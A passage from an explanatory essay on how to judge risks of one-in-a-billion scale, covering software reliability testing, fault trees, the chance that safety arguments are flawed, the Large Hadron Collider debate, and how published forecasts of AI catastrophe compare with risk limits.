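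Fixing faults during testing should improve the software, but each later fix helps less because programmers tend to find the frequent faults first. In one command-and-control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, estimated how long this kind of debugging would take to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. They extrapolated the trends from six programs in an earlier experiment. Just finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Testing faster than real time helps if a system rarely receives inputs. A system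 that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length would save no time.

Cheaper computing has since made very extensive testing feasible in simulators, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years. At 1,000 simulated emergencies a second, three billion would take 35 days. But engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that marks the answers. If the marking program can't recognise some kind of failure, passing three billion tests doesn't show that the system is free of it.

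A developer's good record is not enough evidence either. Suppose ten earlier products all met the required standard. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who began with no view should put the chance that the next one meets it at 11 in 12, which leaves a 1-in-12 chance that it falls short.

### How engineers reach one in a billion

Aviation and nuclear engineers calculate such numbers from the failure rates of parts. Parts fail often enough for engineers to measure these rates. The engineers then draw a fault tree, which starts with a disaster and works back to every combination of failures that could cause it.

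The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the guidance that contains the five severity classes for airliners, gives a simple case in which a catastrophe requires two faults. One fault can go undetected and is present 0.1% of the time. The other occurs once in a million flight-hours. Multiplying the two figures gives a probability of one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean inspections would support the first figure and three million clean hours the second. Redundancy therefore reduces the clean hours needed by a factor of about 1,000, from three billion to three million.

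Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the faults are independent. If a fire or a burst pipe disabled both parts once in ten million hours, the true rate would be about a hundred times the calculated one. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer shows they are independent. Manufacturers must look for parts so close together that one can damage the other, for outside events such as bird strikes, and for shared mistakes in design or maintenance. The FAA doesn't think anyone can yet put useful probabilities on crew errors. For complex software, it relies on a disciplined development process because no one can test every state the system might enter.

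Software engineers have tried to get redundancy by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one input in a million and receive one input a second. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without assuming independence, the same failure rates are compatible with anything from no joint failures to about one in 100 hours.

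John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for all programmers, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that using separate versions still gives some gain over a single version. But nobody can measure that gain at the failure rates that matter. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not include a joint failure.

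Experience in service is better evidence. The FAA has kept the numbers first chosen for Concorde because aircraft designed under its whole approach, including the rules that involve no numbers, have proved acceptably safe. Some complex software has also been extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learn how reliable a system is only after years of use, and regulators often have to decide before then. *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper, quotes an official at the British authority that certified the Airbus A320, who admitted that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

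British nuclear guidelines dealt with the problem by limiting the reliability that could be claimed for safety-critical software. In the early 1990s, the limit was one failure in 10,000 demands, which 30,000 tests without a failure can support. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from a separate system. A computer at the limit, backed by an independent system that fails once in 1,000 demands, would bring the combined failure rate to one in ten million, the figure required for the Sizewell B reactor's protection system. By 2011, the design for a newer British reactor called for one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini found this discouraging because methods for checking such claims had not kept up.

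These methods carry over poorly to AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can't split a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and that a capable system may find ways to fail that its designers never listed. It is also doubtful that the safeguards around a model fail independently. Three safeguards that each stop 99% of attackers would let through one attacker in a million if they worked independently, but one in 100 if the same skilled 1% could defeat all three. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that assessors place AI risks in probability bands at least a factor of ten wide instead of stating exact probabilities.

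### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A calculation of one in a billion is itself the work of people who make mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks the chance of a mistake can matter more than the calculated risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

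A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and thinks that even with a flaw there would be only a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The reader should therefore put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a new calculation that lowered the reported risk to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

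Doubt about an argument that a harm has a one-in-a-billion probability is more likely to raise the estimate than to lower it. Almost every probability is higher than one in a billion, so if the argument fails, whatever estimate replaces it will probably be higher. The same doubts would hardly matter for a calculated risk of 10%.

Ord and colleagues give evidence that 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, too low a figure for the chance of a flaw. Journals had retracted about six in 100,000 of the biomedical papers in a large database. In a statistical model where every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, the rate rose to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British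 Medical Journal* contained errors.

These rates are only a rough guide. Most of the errors in the two journals were rounding or copying mistakes, which would seldom overturn a safety argument, and a report on whether an experiment might destroy the Earth gets more checking than an ordinary paper. But small chances of error add up over a long argument. If an argument has 30 steps, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

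Checking the arithmetic also doesn't reveal mistakes in the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was about a hundred times too low, partly because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from within.

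### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, which the physics laboratory CERN started up near Geneva in 2008, smashes protons together at very high energies. Critics feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the case for the Large Hadron Collider's safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that, under some theories, the Large Hadron Collider could. In 2003 a CERN group replied that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. A pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation then cast doubt on it, and CERN commissioned another study.

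Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published that study in 2008. They argued that several physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay. If the black holes didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the charged ones that cosmic rays make would have stopped inside the Earth and done their damage long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster and concluded that there was no significant risk.

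Ord and colleagues thought this was a good way to build an argument, but not enough to settle whether the risk was acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for a number that low without a further argument, and wanted people from outside physics to help assess it.

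Johnson adds that nearly everyone qualified to judge the collider had some connection with it. All five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division, and one CERN physicist who worked on a safety report called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". Reviews can also miss simple problems, as four engineering reviews did when they overlooked an imbalance of forces that blew apart one of the collider's magnets in a 2007 test. None of this shows that the collider was dangerous, and Johnson doesn't say it was.

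The collider has run for years without destroying the Earth. Taken at face value, ten such years let us conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of its doing so is below about 26% a year. The evidence is weaker than that, because nobody would be left to record the result if the Earth had been destroyed.

### Stacking arguments, and why a flaw may not matter

A second argument can help support a very low estimate. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe in that case is 1 in 1,000, it adds one in a billion to the total risk. The calculated risk is also one in a billion, so the total is two in a billion, about 500 times lower than with one argument.

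Adding a second argument has the same weakness as the voting software, because both arguments can fail together. If one in ten flaws in the first argument comes from an assumption that the second also makes, both fail about once in 10,000 times, and the total falls only to about one in ten million. Physicists who trained together and use the same theories may well find the same things hard. A second argument helps most when it relies on different evidence, as the observations of stars did for the collider.

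The other reply is that a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the activity itself dangerous. For the collider to destroy the Earth, black holes would have to form, last, lose their charge and grow quickly. If each of these had an independent 1-in-100 chance even after the published argument had failed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would be one in 100 million, and the flaw would hardly matter. Physicists once found a gap in a collider safety argument that the Brookhaven laboratory had relied on for five years. The argument had counted the Earth's survival as evidence, although nobody could have been alive to observe its destruction. The corrected analysis put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

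This reply shouldn't be dismissed, since Ord and colleagues leave room for it. But it adds another argument that may be wrong, because the 1-in-100 figures need support too.

People know some tiny probabilities, such as the chance of winning a lottery. If one ticket in 14 million wins, a player's chance is 1 in 14 million. A flaw in that reasoning changes little, because even if someone has rigged the draw, an ordinary player has no reason to think it favours their own ticket. A possible disaster usually isn't one of 14 million similar alternatives. Ord and colleagues make a related argument that although dropping a pencil could conceivably end the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two worries cancel. This no longer holds once someone has described a plausible way for one of the choices to cause the disaster.

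*Probing the Improbable* acknowledges that its own argument could be flawed and calculates the effect on the estimate. Even if there is a 90% chance that this argument is wrong and the reported probability of one in a billion is right, the overall estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### The lower end of the limit curve

The table compares the evidence with the two invented limits, both of which allow a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of ten deaths. Each row gives the largest accident for which that evidence could show that a project meets the limit.

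| Evidence | Lowest yearly probability it supports | Largest accident, α = 1 | Largest accident, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 years of operation, across all similar plants, without an accident | 1 in 10,000 | 100 deaths | about 30 deaths |
| One safety argument, with the figures used above | 1 in a million | 10,000 deaths | about 300 deaths |
| Two such arguments with independent flaws | 2 in a billion | 5 million deaths | about 7,000 deaths |

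The operating record gives a bound, while the other two rows are estimates that depend on guesses about flaws. For an event that kills all eight billion people, the proportional limit is about one in 800 billion per year. Meeting that limit would take three such arguments with independent flaws and a much lower calculated risk. With α = 2, it would take six arguments. It is hard to imagine how anyone could show that six arguments about one new technology share no weakness.

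For the largest harms, the burden of proof therefore matters more than the exponent. If a developer has to show that a project meets the limit, both curves in effect ban any project with a serious route to disaster, although the probability they permit never reaches zero. If an objector has to show that the project exceeds the limit, both curves may allow a project whose true risk is thousands of times the limit.

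A regulator can avoid some of this by asking for things people can check, as Hong Kong's officials do when they limit how much gas a site stores. The nuclear guideline suggests another rule, a cap on the credit given to any one safeguard or argument. Littlewood and Strigini also suggest openly setting a weaker requirement for some systems when they first enter service, and treating this as a political decision about acceptable risk. That makes sense where early failures would be small enough to learn from.

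A limit can be useful even when it is too low for anyone to confirm that a project meets it, because showing that a project exceeds it takes much less evidence. A well-supported estimate of 1 in 1,000 is too high whether the limit is one in a billion or one in a trillion.

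## What estimates of AI catastrophe are worth, and how to compare them with a limit

Most published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe are far above what the limit curves allow. If the estimates were well supported, they would show that AI exceeds the limit. But nearly all of them are opinions, and the people who give them disagree by factors of a hundred or more.

### The main forecasts

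The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers paid participants for persuading each other, but few changed their minds.

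FRI later brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, reports that the concerned group estimated it at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference.

FRI now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, on questions with nearer dates. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2050. The figure is 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%.

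AI models now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading models from different families. The models run weekly, and each does its own research online. In September 2026, AIRO gave a 6% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 10% of people by the end of 2050, but only a 0.47% chance that this would happen by the end of 2030. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

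The highest figures for the near future come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that if organisations and governments added no new safeguards, 18 of the risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical safeguards, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

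| Forecasters | Harm | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction by 2100 | median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction by 2100 | median 0.38% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or comparable social harm, within five years | mean of at least 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | median 62% |
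| Expert panel, mid-2026 | More than 10% of people killed by 2050 | median 2% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | At least 10% of people killed by 2050 | median 6% |

The Delphi figures don't necessarily conflict with the panel's 2%, because the two studies asked about different harms. In its description of the Delphi scale, MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied, so an event counted as catastrophic if it reached that level on any one type of harm. A financial crash that killed nobody could therefore count as catastrophic.

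The studies also equate deaths with money at very different rates. AIRO, which forecasts smaller harms as well, treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, $100 billion equals about 45,000 deaths. The Delphi study pairs $100 billion with a million deaths, and the panel pairs it with 50. Plotting these forecasts by deaths alone may therefore misplace the Delphi study's by a factor of about 20 and the panel's by about 900.

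### The forecasts on the limit curve

The answers to the panel's two questions can still be roughly compared with the invented proportional limit, which allows a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of ten deaths. If the risk is the same every year until the end of 2050, a total risk of 62% is about 4% a year, and a total of 2% is about 1 in 1,200 a year.

| Harm | Panel's forecast, per year | Proportional limit, per year | Forecast divided by limit |
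|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths | about 1 in 25 | 1 in 5,000 | about 200 |
| At least 800 million deaths | about 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 80 billion | about 66 million |

Severity rises by a factor of 16 million between the two rows, but the forecast probability falls by a factor of only about 48. A limit that fell this slowly would have an exponent of about 0.23. The forecasts therefore exceed any limit with an exponent of 1 or more by a much larger factor for the larger disaster. The first row overstates the chance of 50 deaths because $100 billion in damage would also count, but correcting for this would make the forecasts fall even more slowly.

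The risk is unlikely to be the same every year. AIRO gives a 1-in-10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months, while its forecasts for 2030 and 2050 imply an average of about 0.3% a year between those years. A regulator deciding about this year's models might prefer the 12-month figure, although a model released this year could cause harm in later years. Even 1 in 10,000 is about eight million times the limit for 800 million deaths.

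A forecast also covers every AI project in the world, whereas a limit may apply to a single company or model. A few projects probably account for most of the risk, so dividing the panel's figure equally among projects would make little sense. An equal division among 1,000 projects would still leave each about 66,000 times over the limit.

Forecasts also depend on how people are expected to respond to the danger. Some members of the panel gave low probabilities because they expected smaller accidents to prompt protective laws before anything killed 10% of humanity. A government therefore can't cite those low figures as a reason not to pass such laws. The panel's separate forecasts, 1% for slow AI progress and 5% for rapid progress, are more useful for a decision because they show roughly how much faster progress adds to the risk. The comparison is only rough because a world with rapid progress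 may also differ from a slow one in other ways.

### Building an estimate from a scenario

A risk model, like the invented one for biological weapons, replaces a single guess at the probability of a catastrophe with an estimate for each step towards it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build such models in six stages, which they have tried out mainly on cyberattacks:

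1. Choose scenarios that represent the danger, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose evidence about AI that might change them, such as scores on a test of hacking skill.
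5. Ask experts how much a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total harm.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year. An attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so one attack in 16 works. If each successful attack does $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $62.5 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 150, the attacks per group to 15 and the chance of success at each step to 60%. The expected damage rises to about $292 million a year, nearly five times as much, although none of the inputs has risen by more than half.

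Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each input. A computer then draws a value from each range at random, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces statements such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage". The result reflects the experts' uncertainty, but the method can't correct a range that is wrong.

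*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible inputs into three kinds, all with weaknesses. Test results indicate that a model has a skill, but not how often anyone will use it to do harm. Incident records are incomplete and seldom show whether the attacker used AI. Experts can fill the gaps, but they are prone to bias and struggle to give informed answers without data to start from. Murray and colleagues also use language models as substitute experts, because few people know both AI and the particular field of risk.

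The baseline without AI is also becoming harder to estimate. Once most attackers use AI, records of recent attacks will no longer show what people could do without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers may then have to measure the difference AI makes in experiments with volunteers.

Assuming that inputs are independent can distort the result more than any single bad input. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat all inputs as independent, which the evidence rarely justifies. In the example without AI, suppose half the groups are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is still 50%, but about a third of attacks now get through all four steps, instead of one in 16. The expected damage rises from $62.5 million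 to about $328 million.

A Bayesian network can represent such connections. It is a diagram of causes and effects that gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. An event with ten direct causes, each present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts will have good grounds for few of them. Standard networks also can't represent feedback, such as defenders improving because attackers did.

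A risk model can at least show why two people disagree, since one may expect five attackers and the other 50, but its predictions are harder to check. Murray and colleagues say there is too little data on harm from AI for much validation, except partly for biological weapons, where the absence of recent attacks gives an upper bound. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, 20 years without an attack would show only that the yearly chance of one is below about 14%.

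In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same exercise for severe AI risks. This would probably improve estimates of severity more than estimates of probability, because an insurer can calculate what a specified attack would cost without knowing how likely it is.

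### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the forecasts

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) discusses this estimate and jokes that anyone who finds it hard to keep track of all the considerations can just make up a number. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this complaint more fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on such forecasts, but not to forecasting extinction as an academic activity.

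Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events. Insurers do this with car accidents, where choosing a different group of past drivers for comparison might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons are no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

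Another way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to calculate it from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can then use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to the end of humanity.

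That leaves personal judgement. People might trust a forecaster with a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections doesn't necessarily carry over to unprecedented events. If an excellent election forecaster announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts, and found mostly speculation anyone might offer.

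Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can also be a way to show commitment. They acknowledge reasons why forecasts might be too low, but find them less persuasive and leave them aside because people use high estimates to justify restrictions.

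These arguments greatly weaken any claim that the risk is 2% rather than 0.2%, but they do less to show that it is below a strict limit. The 2022 superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the proportional limit for eight billion deaths is 1 in 800 billion a year. The forecast would have to be about 40 million times too high for the true risk to meet the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a forecast with no basis can be wrong by any factor, but a regulator who accepts this also has no basis for thinking the risk is below the limit.

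### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerated risk

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that under the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, exaggerating a rare risk lowers a forecaster's score very little each time, while dismissing one that comes true lowers it a lot. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores −0.010 and someone who gave it 0.1% scores −0.001. If it does happen, they score −4.6 and −6.9 respectively.

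They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, but never goes below 1% and so overstates every rarer risk. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and only slightly. The average difference in score is on the order of 0.01², or 1 in 10,000, while luck makes scores vary by about 0.3 from one event to the next. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead, an assessor would need on the order of 100 million forecasts, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which is based on the squared error.

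Those numbers assume that the forecasters are scored on different sets of events. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck affects them equally and cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough. If every question is also about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. The first forecaster would then expect about five events and the second about ten, and an assessor can count how many happen. An assessor can therefore detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks, given enough questions about rare events.

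This test is impractical for the probabilities at the lower end of a limit curve. If the second forecaster never gave a probability below one in a million, and all the questions were about events rarer than that, exposing the exaggeration would take about ten million questions. The forecaster's habits with other rare events, such as bank failures or volcanic eruptions, might also not carry over to AI.

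Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules encourage someone who considers a wide range of values possible to report the mean, which may be much higher than the median. The mean would mislead a reader who wanted the most typical value, but it is the right number for a regulator concerned with expected deaths.

### AI models as forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. Some of the test's questions come from regularly updated data such as share prices, and others come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast real events (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). On the questions from prediction platforms, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median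 for the first time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the forecasters worked mostly alone, although teams do better. It also noted that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown, which suggests that it copied them. Dominus (2026) later checked 527 entries on ForecastBench and found none that clearly beat the market price, but the superforecasters' median didn't either.

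Part of Good Judgment's objection doesn't apply to a competition that used up-to-date human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that he doubted AI forecasting a year earlier but now thinks it is close to human performance. So the claim of parity seems roughly right for questions that resolve within months.

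That is a reason to give AIRO's forecasts about as much weight as superforecasters' opinions, but it isn't evidence that either can predict a catastrophe in 2050, because their track records are on a different kind of question. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the election forecaster applies equally to a machine forecaster.

Agreement between AI models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their answers shouldn't be treated as independent estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in a 2023 survey, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the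 models probably echo what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

Automated forecasts are more useful for tracking change. AIRO asks the same questions every week, and also asks each model what would happen if AI capabilities grew faster than the model forecasts. With faster growth, the forecast chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 1.42 times as high. If the weekly figures jumped after a new development, a regulator would have a reason to investigate, even if it didn't trust their absolute level.

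### Median, mean or upper end

Suppose an assessor does have a usable range for a project that could cause an accident with 1,000 deaths. The invented proportional limit for such an accident is 1 in 100,000 per year. The assessor's median estimate is 1 in a million per year, and they are 95% confident that the true probability is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. The median is below the limit, but the top of the range is ten times the limit.

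By the median it does, with a factor of ten to spare. By the upper end it fails by a factor of ten. The mean depends on the shape of the range, and a natural choice for an uncertainty expressed in factors is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. Its mean is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. On a bell curve, 95% of the weight lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle, so σ = ln(100)/1.96, or about 2.35. Then e^(σ²/2) is about 16, and the mean is about 1.6 in 100,000. The project narrowly fails.

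The mean is the right figure for limiting expected harm. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of being perfectly safe and a 10% chance of having a defect that gives it a 1-in-1,000 chance of exploding this year. Its overall chance of exploding is 1 in 10,000, the mean of the two possibilities weighted by their probabilities. The median is zero, which would make the machine seem harmless. In the lognormal example, the mean gives 0.016 expected deaths per year, above the 0.01 that the proportional limit allows.

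The next table keeps the median at one in a million and changes only how uncertain the assessor is.

| 95% range around the median | Mean | Upper end | Verdict by the mean, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 either way | 2 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | meets the limit |
| Factor of 100 either way | 16 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | exceeds it slightly |
| Factor of 1,000 either way | about 370 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | exceeds it by a factor of 37 |

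(The last mean treats every value above 1 as 1. Without that correction, about a third of it would come from probabilities above 100%, which are impossible.)

An assessor who knows less therefore arrives at a higher mean, even with the same median. That is reasonable, because there is more room for the risk to be serious. But the mean then depends on the part of the range the assessor knows least about. In the middle row, about 65% of the mean comes from the highest 2.5% of the possible values. Two assessors who agree on the median and the 95% range but assume different tails can reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is within the limit.

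Using the upper end avoids some of this, since an assessor only has to state one high value and doesn't have to describe everything beyond it. It also rewards research, because a developer who narrows the range from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 brings the upper end down to the limit without changing the machine. But the upper end doesn't measure expected harm, so using it can lead a regulator to reject a poorly understood project in favour of a well-understood one that will kill more people on average.

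Pooling several people's estimates raises the same choice. In the 2023 survey, the AI researchers' median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. If the concerned group's 25% and the sceptics' 0.1% count equally, their ordinary average is about 12.5%, while their geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 1.6%. Which average to use depends on why the groups disagree, and a survey can't settle that. The ordinary average is right if one group is correct and nobody knows which, while the geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are making noisy guesses at the same quantity.

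AIRO and the expert panel report medians, while the Delphi study reports means, so the Delphi figures would probably look higher even if everyone had answered the same question. But a mean can also be lower than the median. AIRO's four models had a median of 6% for 2050, so the middle two averaged 6%. The lowest gave 1.5% and the highest 7.5%, which makes the mean of all four about 5.25%.

### Belief and Plausibility

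Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, thinks a single probability leaves out too much. He imagines that someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. One side in six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. Someone who assumes that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3.

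For AI, Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6.

An expert who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe might mean C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, with no ignorance. Or they might have almost no evidence either way, with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and ignorance of 0.996. Lohn shows that the concerned group and the sceptics could share a Belief of 0.0005. The sceptics would reach 0.1% by being nearly half certain that no catastrophe will happen, and the concerned group would reach 25% by having almost no evidence against one. They would then disagree about how strong the evidence for safety is. The studies didn't collect these quantities, so nobody knows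 whether the groups meant this.

Combining experts this way can give widely varying results. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the two experts conflict, and the result depends on how the analyst treats the conflict. One standard rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of about 4%. Another treats the conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that the inputs are still attempts to quantify what nobody knows.

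The method may be mainly useful for the questions it gives officials to ask. He recommends that officials who ask for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen, and how strong it is that the harm won't. An official who hears "25%, with almost no evidence either way" should respond differently from one who hears "25%, and we understand it well". In the first case, research could change the estimate completely, so it may be worth waiting for the results.

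Whether a risk meets a limit can depend on whether we compare the limit with the risk's Belief or its Plausibility. If the highest acceptable chance of a star is 1/4, the Belief of 1/6 is within the limit, but the Plausibility of 4/6 is above it. Someone who requires proof of danger before forbidding the roll would therefore allow it, but someone who requires proof of safety would not.

### Who should have to prove what

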